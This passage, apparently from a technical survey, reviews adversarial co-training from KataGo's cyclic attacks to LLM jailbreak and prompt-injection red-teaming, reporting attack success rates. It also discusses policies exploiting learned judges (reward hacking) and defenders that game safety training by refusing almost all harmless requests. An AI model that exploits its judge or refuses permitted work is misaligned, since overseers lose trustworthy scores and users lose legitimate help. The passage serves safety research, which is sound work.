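The data in *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) strongly support the second explanation. The team played every version of KataGo against every adversary, which is in effect the ancestral test described earlier. With at least 16 visits, each version typically beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. A cycling policy would have started losing to some early adversary again. The paper reports that the robustness covered previous adversaries but did not transfer to unseen ones.

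KataGo kept its old defences partly because the window of recent games it trained on happened to be large enough to hold the games from all nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this, but the window worked as an archive. The adversary's window held only its recent games, yet later versions of the adversary still beat the earlier versions of KataGo.

All nine adversaries used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and position of the groups and in the pattern of stones inside the ring. The last attack was more than a return to an old one, because the final KataGo still beat the adversaries from the middle rounds. Someone who saw only the games could mistake it for cycling, since the adversaries from the middle rounds and the last round all used small inner groups.

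These attacks look much the same to a human player, who could almost certainly stop all of them after learning to stop one. KataGo seems to have learned a separate answer to each variant. The accumulated examples kept old failures from returning, but each example protected KataGo only against very similar attacks.

Nine rounds can't show that the supply of new attacks is endless. Tseng and colleagues found it hopeful that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, they used 282 GPU-days to train KataGo and 5,114 to train the adversaries, about 18 times as much. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and that the obstacle is the compute needed to find the attacks.

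Whether this is realistic depends on how many attacks it would take. If each round used as much compute as these nine did on average, a hundred rounds would take about 60,000 GPU-days, more than the 41,511 used to train the May 2024 KataGo. If a few hundred variants were enough, a way to find attacks with much less compute would make the plan practical. If millions are needed, the network will have to learn more from each one.

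### A decoder with 256 possible inputs

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (Ikeda, 2025) found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. Quantum computers make frequent errors, and a *decoder* infers from measurements whether an error has corrupted the stored information. Ikeda's decoder was a neural network that read eight bits. The adversary, a second network, tried to flip as few bits as possible to make the decoder report an error where there was none.

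The adversary succeeded in 91.2 per cent of 9,206 held-out cases, with an average of 1.02 bit flips per success, and most successful attacks flipped the same bit. After Ikeda retrained the policy on the adversary's examples, the original adversary succeeded in only 16.2 per cent of cases. Ikeda then trained a new adversary from scratch, and it found a different bit to exploit. Successful attacks on the old weak point had fallen by 96 per cent.

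The fall from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent measures protection against only the old adversary. Ikeda gives no overall success rate for the new one, so the study doesn't show how much harder the decoder had become to fool. The study also included only one round of retraining, so it can't show whether further rounds would reopen the first weakness.

Some of the stored examples may also have been invalid. Ikeda labelled every altered pattern "no error" because the pattern it came from had no error. But eight bits allow only 256 patterns, so an altered pattern may be identical to one that a real error often produces. In that case "error" would be a reasonable answer, and retraining would teach the decoder to miss real errors. The decoder's accuracy on unaltered data fell from about 96 to 94.5 per cent. Ikeda attributes this to the common trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but wrong labels could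 have contributed. An engineer could check by comparing the decoder's answer for each of the 256 patterns with how often that pattern accompanied a real error in the data.

### Replaying, testing and pruning

An engineer who trains a network on stored counterexamples has to decide how much of the training data should come from them. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo on 82 per cent ordinary self-play games and 18 per cent games against the adversary. KataGo learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so self-play supplied about 90 per cent of the data. In preliminary tests, self-play shares of 80 per cent or less often made general play much worse, and shares of 95 per cent or more slowed the defence. Even with the chosen mix, KataGo became weaker, and after nine rounds it lost 66 per cent of its games against the original version with equal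 search.

KataGo's developers started only 0.08 per cent of games from hand-built positions at first, and later a few tenths of a per cent. The win rate of Wang and colleagues' adversary eventually collapsed, but only after several hundred million training steps. These proportions suit one program and one type of attack, so they are better as starting points than as rules.

The engineer can also use stored counterexamples as regression tests, running them after each round of training to check that old failures haven't returned. This takes far less computation than training. When results are random, she needs enough trials to make a pass meaningful. If the policy loses none of 200 games against an adversary, its true loss rate against that adversary is probably below 1.5 per cent, by the 3/n rule. These tests can't replace a fresh search for adversaries, because the nine-round KataGo would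 have passed them with a reasonable threshold and still lost to new adversaries.

As constraints accumulate, the engineer may want to prune redundant ones. This is safe for linear models, because a linear requirement that holds at every corner of the input region holds throughout it. Boetius and colleagues used this fact to repair database-indexing models with one input, where only two points per requirement matter. Their method solves for the best model directly and succeeded in 72 per cent of cases under the stricter error limit, compared with 58 and 30 per cent for two existing methods.

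When the policy is a neural network, a constraint that is redundant for the current parameters may be the only one that prevents a failure after the next round. If two stored attacks are a distance r apart and the loss has Lipschitz constant C with respect to the attack, their losses differ by at most Cr, which is a reason to thin out near-duplicates in the training data. Keeping the full set for regression tests reveals pruning mistakes.

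The same inequality extends one counterexample to a region. Suppose the drone's drift changes by at most 0.02 metres for each degree of wind direction. If the engineer requires a drift of at most 0.9 metres in a stored gust, the one-metre limit holds for gusts up to 5 degrees to either side of it. For a large network, the values of C she can prove are often too large to be useful. She can train on nearby variants instead, as Mandal and colleagues did with their spacecraft, but this gives no guarantee.

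The Go attacks also suggest that nearness is not always the right way to define a region, since two positions can contain the same weakness and still differ in most of their stones. Tseng and colleagues propose searches that need less computation, such as latent adversarial training, which disturbs the network's internal activity directly and so doesn't require finding an actual game that triggers the failure. They have not tested this on KataGo.

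## Attackers and defenders trained together in language models

Researchers usually use a language model to judge whether an attack on another language model worked, since there are no rules that decide the winner as there are in Go. In each round of training, an attacker model (the adversary) writes a prompt designed to make the defender model (the policy) misbehave, the defender answers, and the judge, a verifier that can make mistakes, scores the exchange. Reinforcement learning then makes both models more likely to produce outputs like their high-scoring ones.

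In a *jailbreak*, the attacker tries to get the defender to give harmful help that it should refuse. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker tries to override the instructions of the people the defender works for, often through a web page or email that the defender reads during a task. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which an attack makes the model fail.

### Why refusing everything must not win

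If the defender's only goal is to avoid harmful answers, it can refuse every request. Its loss is then zero under any attack, which solves the minimax problem but makes the model useless. Training therefore has to include enough harmless requests. Suppose half the requests are harmless, and the defender earns a point for each harmful request it refuses and each harmless one it answers. Refusing everything earns 50 points per hundred requests, while refusing 95 per cent of the harmful ones and answering 98 per cent of the harmless ones earns 96.5. But if 99 of every hundred requests are harmful, refusing everything earns 99 points and the selective defender earns about 95.

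In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with a defence based on latent adversarial training, the method that Tseng and colleagues suggested for Go. The defence stopped nearly all harmful answers, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered on one benchmark fell from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent.

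Training can reward usefulness in several ways. Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' training method, counts an unnecessary refusal as a win for the attacker, which keeps this part of the game zero-sum. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) adds training examples that rank the original model's answer to a harmless request above a refusal.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that exactly opposite rewards make the attacker's task too easy. If gibberish counts as a failure for the defender, the attacker can win by provoking gibberish. Their method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker only when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or the reverse. For a harmful request, the outcomes are:

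| Defender's answer | Defender | Attacker with opposite rewards | Attacker in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe information on a related topic | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Harmful help | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Gibberish | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

Both sides can fail at once, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the convergence and recurrence theorems for zero-sum games don't apply directly.

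### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a harmful or harmless request as an attack, then responds to it as the defender. It can reason privately before writing in either role. The method does not store old attacks, so the defender always faces the current version of itself and can retain what it learned from earlier attacks only in the model's parameters.

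Liu and colleagues support the design with a theorem. Suppose the judge gives each answer a score between −1 and 1, and a plain refusal scores 0. If the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender scores at least 0 on every possible prompt, which counts as safe in the theorem. The defender could always refuse everything and score 0, so its equilibrium score can't be lower. If some prompt pushed the score below 0, the attacker would switch to it, so the pair would not be in equilibrium.

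The guarantee depends on the judge, because an answer that the judge wrongly scores as safe still counts as safe. For prompts the equilibrium attacker never sends, the argument limits only the average score. A defender that gave a harmful answer (−1) one time in ten and a good one (+1) otherwise would average 0.8 on such a prompt. More importantly, the theorem describes the equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching it exactly is difficult in practice.

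They trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 26,000 requests, half of them harmless. The most useful baseline is the same defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. Compared with this baseline, self-play reduced the attack success rate for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50.5 to 37.2 per cent on WildJailbreak and from 12.2 to 8.0 per cent on WildGuardTest. The two methods performed about equally on the DAN benchmark, at 10.6 and 10.4 per cent.

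Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30 per cent of attacks under self-play.

Liu and colleagues also tested the trained defenders against three adaptive attack methods, which search for weaknesses in the particular model under attack. Against the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate of one method, PAIR, fell from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent. But X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded in 66 per cent of cases, down from 76. Against the 7-billion-parameter model, X-Teaming succeeded in 80 per cent of cases.

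### AdvGame: separate models and paired comparisons

Paulus and colleagues train the attacker and defender as separate models, because a model that will write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe as a defender. Their judge compares two answers and picks the better one, which language models do more reliably than they score a single answer. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely.

AdvGame has no archive either, but it generates the attacks and answers used in training with a running average of each model's recent parameters. This average reaches back at most some tens of steps in a run of up to 1,000, so it smooths the updates but can't protect against an attack that returns after hundreds of steps.

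Paulus and colleagues also prove that their game has a unique equilibrium if each model can choose its output for each input independently. The best answer to one prompt then doesn't depend on which other prompts the attacker sends, so a single defender is the best response to every attacker. Such a game lacks the trade-off that makes best responses cycle in the P/R table.

In a real network, shared parameters can bring the trade-off back. It also returns without shared parameters when a prompt could plausibly come from either a harmful or a harmless request, because the equilibrium answer depends on the original request and a deployed defender sees only the attacker's version of it.

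The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, as Paulus and colleagues measured them.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, fixed attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak, fixed attacks | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| DAN, fixed attacks | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 |
| PAIR, adaptive | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP, adaptive | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG, adaptive, with access to the model's parameters | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |

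AdvGame does much better than Self-RedTeam on every test except GCG, which produces unreadable text that AdvGame was not designed to resist. Fixed tests can miss many successful attacks. On harmful requests from HarmBench, stored attacks succeed against AdvGame 4.7 per cent of the time, while the most successful adaptive method succeeds 25.3 per cent of the time. Safety training also reduced Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmless WildJailbreak requests that resemble harmful ones, from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent.

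It is less clear how much the learning attacker contributed. When Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker only to produce the right format, the HarmBench rate rose from 4.7 to 5.1 per cent and the WildJailbreak rate from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent. Scoring answers one at a time raised these rates to 14.1 and 30.8 per cent, and removing the running average raised them to 19.9 and 49.5 per cent. On these fixed tests, the judge's method and the stability of training mattered more than a learning attacker, although such an attacker may help most outside fixed tests.

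### Alternating updates with GRPO

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a method, AdvGRPO, that is closer to the drone engineer's loop. The attacker trains for ten steps against a frozen defender, then the defender trains for ten steps against a frozen attacker. Neither side trains to a best response, and the method keeps no archive.

The name comes from *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i has reward rᵢ, and the group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its learning signal is

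Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ

If one of four attacks succeeds with a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the successful attack has a signal of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four fail, σ is zero and the formula is undefined, so AdvGRPO sets the signal to zero. The attacker then learns nothing from that group, which is a small-scale case of disengagement.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had the same problem across whole training runs. When both models started without special training, the defender dominated because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones, so they trained the attacker alone first. Skipping this stage raised the average WildJailbreak rate from 21.8 to 32.1 per cent over three runs of each version, though the results varied widely. Alternating every step instead of every ten made little difference: the rate was 22.9 per cent.

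Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B defender against attackers with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. Training against the larger attacker reduced the attack success rate more, from 18.8 to 4.7 per cent on HarmBench and from 85.9 to 21.2 per cent on WildJailbreak. With the smaller attacker, the rates fell to 8.1 and 31.7 per cent. These figures are hard to compare with AdvGame's because Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the scores for AdvGame and Self-RedTeam from the AdvGame paper, which reported a HarmBench score of 31.6 per cent for the untrained model, not 18.8.

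The attacker also settled on a narrow set of strategies, and two techniques for keeping its wording varied did not restore their variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this narrowing may explain why the defender still failed on 24.0 per cent of DAN attacks. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) considers whether defender updates cause such narrowing. If they do, it should be weaker or absent against a frozen defender. Liu and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since their attacker narrowed far more when its defender was frozen.

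### Fine-tuning on an archive of successful attacks

*Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEMMA, a method for models that read both images and text. Its search uses a language model, Qwen3-Max, to rewrite the text of attacks, and adds every relevant successful attack to a cumulative archive. The defender then trains on archived attacks paired with refusals, mixed with a much larger amount of harmless conversation.

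On Qwen3-VL-8B, the attack success rate on the VLGuard benchmark was 17.9 per cent for the original model, 13.2 per cent after ordinary training on a fixed set of attacks, and 5.1 per cent with CEMMA. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a more vulnerable model, the corresponding rates were 66.7, 39.5 and 34.2 per cent. After CEMMA, Qwen3-VL-8B refused none of the requests in the test of harmless requests, so its improvement did not come from refusing everything.

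The experiment is too small to show that the archive prevents forgetting. It ran for only three generations with 20 candidates each, so the archive could hold at most about 60 attacks. Some scores, such as 88.9 and 92.3 per cent, match 8 of 9 and 12 of 13, which suggests very small test sets. Shi and colleagues also compared the archive with a fixed dataset rather than with training on only the newest attacks.

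*DACE* (2026) selects old attacks according to how dangerous they still seem. It combines new attacks with a sample from an archive in each training batch. If a stored attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, its estimated chance of success is

(1 + s)/(2 + s + f)

An attack with three successes and one failure gets an estimate of 4/6, or about 0.67. DACE draws a random value around each estimate and replays the attacks with the highest values, so attacks with uncertain estimates are sometimes replayed too. Older results gradually count for less because the defender has changed since. This avoids spending most of the computation on attacks that no longer work, though a rare old threat may still go untested for a long time.

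### GPT-Red

The largest published case comes from OpenAI, which reported all the results itself. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5, with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. The training was mainly on prompt injections. In each round, the attacker could change one part of the material a defender would read, and could test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. The attacker was rewarded if the attack was valid and achieved its goal, while the defender had to resist it and still finish the original task.

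Wallace and colleagues studied the training dynamics in smaller experiments with one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 models as the defender. The attacker's success rate dipped repeatedly. They report that each dip occurred when the defender learned to resist a type of attack, after which the attacker found another. A success rate measured between the current attacker and the current defender can't show progress, because a cycle could produce the same curve.

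They also ran a cross-generation test, as described earlier, by testing saved attackers against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers were nearly always better against every saved defender. If training had cycled, success against a given defender would have risen and fallen from earlier to later attackers, as in the grid for P1, P2 and P3. The defender's scores on held-out tests also rose fairly steadily during training. These results are good evidence against large-scale cycling in these experiments. But the cross-generation test covers one kind of task, and an overall success rate could hide individual weaknesses that disappear and return.

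In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses reduced this narrowing. In one run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the others, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its target. The full run included past production models up to GPT-5.5 as defenders. GPT-Red therefore keeps old defenders to train the attacker, whereas CEMMA keeps old attacks to train the defender.

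OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and tested the result in several ways:

- In a copy of a public prompt-injection competition from 2025, which was not part of training, GPT-Red's attack success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4 per cent.
- On held-out attacks, datasets and an entire held-out domain, GPT-5.6 defended successfully in between just over 50 and 89 per cent of cases.
- GPT-5.6 resisted all the stored attacks that people had written for the competition, after a human check corrected one grading error.

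GPT-Red generated a set of attacks. GPT-5.6 trained on the less successful half, and the held-out attacks included the more successful half. This makes the test demanding, and some of the remaining failures come from ambiguous tasks or grading errors. Even so, the failure rate below 4 per cent applies only to this exercise.

### What these tests can detect

A defender that cycles may still score well on a fixed benchmark, depending on when training stops, so a single score for the finished model is weak evidence about cycling. The table shows which groups tested their defenders beyond a single final score.

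| System | Old attackers against later defenders | Adaptive attackers from outside the training loop | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | No | Three search methods | No |
| AdvGame | No | Three search methods | No |
| AdvGRPO | No | No | No |
| CEMMA | No | No | No |
| GPT-Red | Yes, in a smaller experiment | No | Stored attacks only |

Only the GPT-Red work tests for cycling directly. The adaptive tests of Self-RedTeam and AdvGame show that the defenders' gains extend beyond the attackers they trained with, but not whether either defender lost earlier skills during training. AdvGRPO's rewards fluctuated for about 500 steps before settling, which could reflect cycling, steady adaptation or noise.

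None of these groups trained a new attacker from scratch against the finished defender. In the exercise with a success rate below 4 per cent, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, which made the test much stronger than a fixed set of attacks. GPT-Red had also found more working attacks than human competitors against the older GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. KataGo could still defend against the adversaries it had trained with, yet it lost most games to some new ones. GPT-5.6 could have a similar weakness that the published tests would not reveal.

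The human attacks have a related limitation. People wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and couldn't change them after seeing how it responded.

### Adaptive attacks on deployed models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the answer was harmful. The table gives success rates in per cent.

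| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17 | 0.04 | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Adaptive search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Adaptive search, counting only attempts that got an answer | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |

Against Opus 4.8, the study's adaptive search succeeded about 50 times as often per attempt as the fixed disguises, which shows how misleading a fixed set of attacks can be. The study does not test co-training or give details of how Anthropic trained these models.

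Robustness also did not rise steadily across versions. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was much more vulnerable to persuasion than Fable 5, but adaptive search on child safety requests succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. One defence may have weakened as another improved. However, Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 and did not retest Fable 5 with that attacker, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

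Refusals also complicate the comparison. Fable 5 gave a non-empty answer to only 56.1 per cent of the attempts, compared with 91.0 per cent for Opus 4.8. When Franco excluded empty answers, adaptive search succeeded almost equally often against the two models. Giving no answer to a harmful request is a legitimate defence, but the study included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether Fable 5's lower attack success rate came with a tendency to refuse those too.

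## Training the verifier along with the policy

Most of the language-model defences in the previous section trained against a learning attacker but kept the judge fixed. Some newer methods train the judge too. This adds a difficulty, because when a judge rejects an essay, the essay may be bad or the judge may be wrong, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. The drone example avoids this problem because anyone can measure that a gust pushed the drone 1.6 metres.

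### What a judge should be rewarded for

An adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward. A verifier trained with that reward could maximize it by rejecting every output. If the verifier were instead rewarded for agreeing with the policy, it could accept every output, and the policy would get a perfect score whatever it produced. The verifier should be rewarded for correct verdicts, and the correct answers must come from a source other than the verifier or the policy.

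Besides cycling, the policy and verifier can drift together towards satisfying a standard that nobody wants. An archive of past policies doesn't prevent this, because a bad verifier will misjudge the old policies as well.

Freezing the judge prevents drift, but a frozen judge cannot adapt as the policy changes. The policy may learn to pass everything, as with any fixed set of tests, or it may find bad outputs that the judge accepts. Suppose a frozen judge wrongly accepts one bad answer in a thousand. A policy that tries a thousand different bad answers has about a 63 per cent chance that at least one is accepted, and reinforcement learning then makes answers of that kind more common.

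*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) measures drift in a setting small enough to compute exactly. The policy writes sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, which gives 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed true quality. The judge starts with scores that partly match the true quality. In the basic version, both then train on the policy's outputs without access to the true quality.

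In most of the five basic runs, true quality rose in the first iteration and then barely moved. The judge's scores kept rising, although they matched true quality less and less. By the third iteration, the policy was writing almost the same sequence every time, so the judge was learning from very few examples. The table gives average results at the end of training. A correlation of 1 means the judge ranks all outputs correctly.

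| Judge | True quality of the policy's outputs | Judge's rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Reset at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Updated once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Updated once per ten, with some true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Corrected throughout with true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

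The frozen judge stayed much more accurate than the basic one, but the policy trained with it ended up hardly better. Slower updates helped more than any other single change that didn't need true labels. Sarr reports the best of several settings for most versions, so small differences between rows mean little. A world of 4,096 sequences also may not resemble language. Still, the experiment shows that a rising score from the judge is not evidence that the policy has improved.

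### A critic that learns and a validator that does not

One way to prevent drift is to let the second player decide only where to look for an error. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, treat an answer as correct only if it meets every requirement c:

min over c of R(answer, c) = 1

Here R is 1 if the answer meets the requirement and 0 otherwise. This is the worst-case loss with requirements in place of attacks. Checking every requirement takes too much computation, so a language model, the critic, picks one that the answer probably fails. An external validator, which is not trained, then checks whether the answer meets that requirement. If the answer fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it passes, the policy gets 1 and the critic gets 0. The two models can't increase their rewards by converging on a lax standard, because the validator determines both rewards.

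In one task, the policy wrote short biographies, and the validator checked the critic's chosen fact against Wikipedia. With Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies, 65.3 per cent of the original model's facts were correct. Training with a frozen reward model raised this to 72.3 per cent, checking every fact during training raised it to 86.7 per cent, and RLAC raised it to 88.9 per cent. RLAC used 76,800 checks, while checking every fact took 438,949. RLAC's biographies contained fewer errors than those from the method that checked every fact (3.0 against 3.8), but also slightly fewer correct facts (24.3 against 25.1).

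Wu and colleagues then varied the parts, using the smaller Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Learning critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Training on random verdicts made the policy slightly worse, so the fixed part that gives the verdicts has to be reliable. The policy trained with the frozen critic had the highest share of correct facts, partly because it stated fewer facts. By the end of training, about 81 per cent of the facts that the frozen critic flagged were correct, compared with about 60 per cent for the learning critic.

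In a second task, the critic proposed test cases for programs. Over three rounds, the share of tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent with a frozen critic, but stayed above 39 per cent with a learning critic. With one starting model, RLAC averaged 53.2 per cent across several coding benchmarks, compared with 52.3 per cent for training on all the stored tests. The gain was small, but RLAC ran about 192,000 tests, while the other method ran 7.86 million.

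RLAC needs a validator that can check any possible error the critic names. It can't correct the validator's mistakes, because the policy and the critic are both trained as if its verdicts were correct.

### Tests that confirm and tests that crash

In programming, running the code can provide the fixed check. An ordinary unit test pairs an input with an expected output. A model that writes such tests must produce the correct output itself, so its tests are reliable only for inputs it can already solve. Once the policy can solve them too, nearly every program passes and the tests no longer separate good programs from bad.

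In *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026), the adversary writes only inputs and looks for ones that make a program crash or run forever. In the paper's example, a program wrongly assumes that every cycle in a graph has another node leading into it. The program passes an ordinary test but crashes on an adversarial input that contains a cycle without one.

One language model plays both roles. In each round, it writes 16 programs and 16 adversarial inputs per problem. Each program gets the score

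0.6 × (share of ground-truth tests passed) + 0.4 × (share of adversarial inputs survived)

The policy trains on at most the two best programs per problem. The adversary is rewarded for inputs that crash some of the programs but not others. The method discards inputs that crash every program, because they may be invalid. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. ReasonFlux is a comparable model trained with tests that confirm expected outputs.

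| Model size and benchmark | Original model | ReasonFlux | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, CodeContests | 41.7 | 24.0 | 46.7 |
| 4 billion parameters, MBPP | 25.6 | 33.3 | 35.8 |
| 4 billion parameters, LiveCodeBench | 32.4 | 33.2 | 37.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, CodeContests | 23.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 |
| 7 billion parameters, MBPP | 24.1 | 29.5 | 28.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, LiveCodeBench | 30.4 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

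ACE does better in five of the six rows, but the models were trained separately, so the type of test may not explain the whole difference. A more direct experiment replaced the adversary's inputs with random ones, which lowered the CodeContests score from 34.8 to 30.7 per cent. With an adversary that wrote tests but never learned, the score was 24.9 per cent. Neither version has a learning adversary, so something else must explain the gap of almost six points between them, which makes the adversary's contribution hard to measure. The 34.8 per cent is also well below the 46.7 per cent in the main results for the same starting model and benchmark.

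Huang and colleagues say that the loop needs no ground-truth code, but it does need ground-truth tests, which keep the standard from drifting. These tests carry 60 per cent of the score, and a program must pass at least 80 per cent of them to be used for training. The rest of the score comes from surviving adversarial inputs, which a program does if it finishes normally, even with a wrong answer. A program that passes every ground-truth test but crashes on half the adversarial inputs therefore scores 0.8. Adding code that catches every error and prints any output would raise its score to 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

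### Replacing the judge only at set times

Essays and proofs have no simple validator, so a judge has to assess the whole output. The system in Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues' *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), or RQGM, lets such judges improve but changes them only at set times. It keeps an archive of programs, each containing agents that do tasks, judges that score them, and an agent that edits the code of both. The search runs in epochs:

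1. Freeze one judge and use it to score the task agents throughout the epoch.
2. Meanwhile, test new judges on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels.
3. At the end of the epoch, replace the judge only if a challenger does better on the anchor.
4. Delete every score that depended on the old judge.

Step 3 compares judges cautiously, scoring each by the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S is the number of verdicts it got right and F the number it got wrong. A challenger with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 scores about 0.64, so it can't replace a judge with 80 out of 100, which scores about 0.73.

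In the paper-writing experiment, the anchor was a set of human-written papers with known accept-or-reject decisions. The baseline was a similar search with a frozen judge. On average, four language-model reviewers accepted 21.8 per cent of the baseline's papers, 38.8 per cent of RQGM's at a similar search cost, and 40.5 per cent of RQGM's at about five times the cost. One of the four reviewers came from RQGM itself. Without it, the averages were 25.7, 42.0 and 43.7 per cent, so the advantage doesn't depend on that reviewer. No human reviewer assessed the papers.

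In a separate run, a fixed reviewer was accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers by the end, so further improvement could not raise the writer's score.

The results for mathematical proofs are more troubling. Three graders marked solutions to 20 Olympiad problems, each out of 7. The two that had not evolved with RQGM's prover gave it an average of 4.03, about the same as the 4.08 they gave a hand-built prover. The third, which had evolved with RQGM's prover, gave it about 4.9 and the hand-built prover about 4.05. This grader gave full marks to 60 per cent of the RQGM prover's proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 40 and 45 per cent.

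This would be expected if the policy and the grader had drifted together despite the anchor. It could also be harmless, since the grader had learned to credit terse proofs and proofs that differ from the reference solution, and it agreed with human grades better than the other graders did. Human grades for these proofs would show which explanation is right.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks, RQGM's best coder passed 82.1 per cent of the 28 held-out tasks (23) and the baseline's passed 75.0 per cent (21). The verdicts of its judge, a code reviewer, may have contributed little to this gain. The code reviewers that RQGM installed before the final one accepted between 82 and 100 per cent of the patches that failed the tests. The final reviewer accepted only 20.8 per cent of failing patches, but also only 35.0 per cent of passing ones. The search had already produced the best coder before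 this reviewer took over. A poor judge can still pass step 3, which only requires it to beat the old judge on the anchor.

The anchor also limits progress. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge in *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) that the anchor ties the judge to whatever the labelled examples can measure.

### Ten labelled examples

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller anchor. Its system, Double Ratchet, improves an agent's skills together with the metric that scores them. The metric combines small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. The search favours metrics that agree with ten labelled reference items and also uses agreement on unlabelled outputs as a guide. A second labelled set is held out from the search as an audit.

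The audit matters because a search can easily find a metric that matches all ten items by luck. A metric that accepts or rejects at random gets all ten right one time in 1,024, so a search through 5,000 such metrics would find about five with perfect scores.

On writing code, writing database queries and generating reports, Double Ratchet achieved 88 to 110 per cent of the improvement that the same agent made when scored by ground truth or the best available rubric. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards tied to the anchor, the metric collapsed into a detector that no longer distinguished good outputs from bad. Removing the process that creates and retires detectors did not cause this collapse.

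For reports, the safeguards inside the loop did not stop some skills from coming to exploit the rubric. An independent judge caught this, and adding one detector fixed it. Another judge then preferred the evolved reports to those from before training in 77 per cent of the pairs it decided. This figure leaves out undecided pairs, so if the judge had decided only half of all pairs, it would have preferred the evolved report in 38.5 per cent of the total.

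### Past errors as permanent tests for judges

Constraint accumulation also works for judges, with the judge taking the policy's place. A counterexample is then an output that the judge got wrong. The engineer confirms the error with outside evidence, stores the output with its correct verdict, and from then on accepts only judges that get every stored case right.

| Judge | Polished but wrong proof | Terse but correct proof |
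|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Accepts | Accepts |
| Strict | Rejects | Rejects |
| Careful | Rejects | Accepts |

An engineer who corrects only the verifier's latest error can cycle between a lenient verifier, which accepts a flawed proof, and a strict one, which rejects a valid proof. If she stores both proofs with the correct verdicts and tests each new verifier on them, only a verifier that judges both correctly will pass, so she won't return to either of the others.

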